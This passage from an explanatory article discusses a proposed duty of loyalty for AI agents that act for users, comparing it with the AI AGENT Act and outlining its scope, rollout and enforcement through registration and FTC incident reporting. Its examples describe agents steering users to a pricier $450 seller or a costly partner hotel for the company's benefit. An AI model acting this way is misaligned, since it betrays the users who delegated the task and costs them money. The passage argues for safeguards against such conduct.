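The $450 purchase would break the first two rules. Disclosure alone would not excuse it, because the ban on steering applies separately. The proposal is more flexible about data than the AI AGENT Act, since users could agree to advertising or to training models on their conversations. This would help users who understand what they are accepting, but it would also give companies a reason to keep asking until people agreed.

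The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated, and only within that task. The model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary for a pension plan only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer can therefore owe workers loyalty when it manages their pensions but not when it sets their wages. Similarly, an AI company would have to be loyal when its agent bought something for a user, but could still advertise its own subscriptions outside that task.

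This limit answers the objection that a company can't put every user's interests first in everything it does. It also leaves a gap. If a chatbot recommends the $450 seller and the user clicks "buy", the user may not have delegated any authority to the chatbot, but could still lose the same $25 by relying on the same biased judgment.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply a duty of loyalty first in health care and finance, where companies already manage to combine duties to patients or clients with duties to shareholders. The duty would extend to ordinary shopping agents later. This order makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst losses first, although shopping agents already serve hundreds of millions of people.

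Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect most enforcement to come from private lawsuits. The verifiable identities they want for agents would also show what the user has authorised. The AI AGENT Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards for this, but registration would not depend on following them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make following the standards a condition of registration. They would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including when an agent books a costly partner hotel. Such reports could reveal a pattern that no single traveller would notice, but the company that profits from the booking would decide whether to report it.
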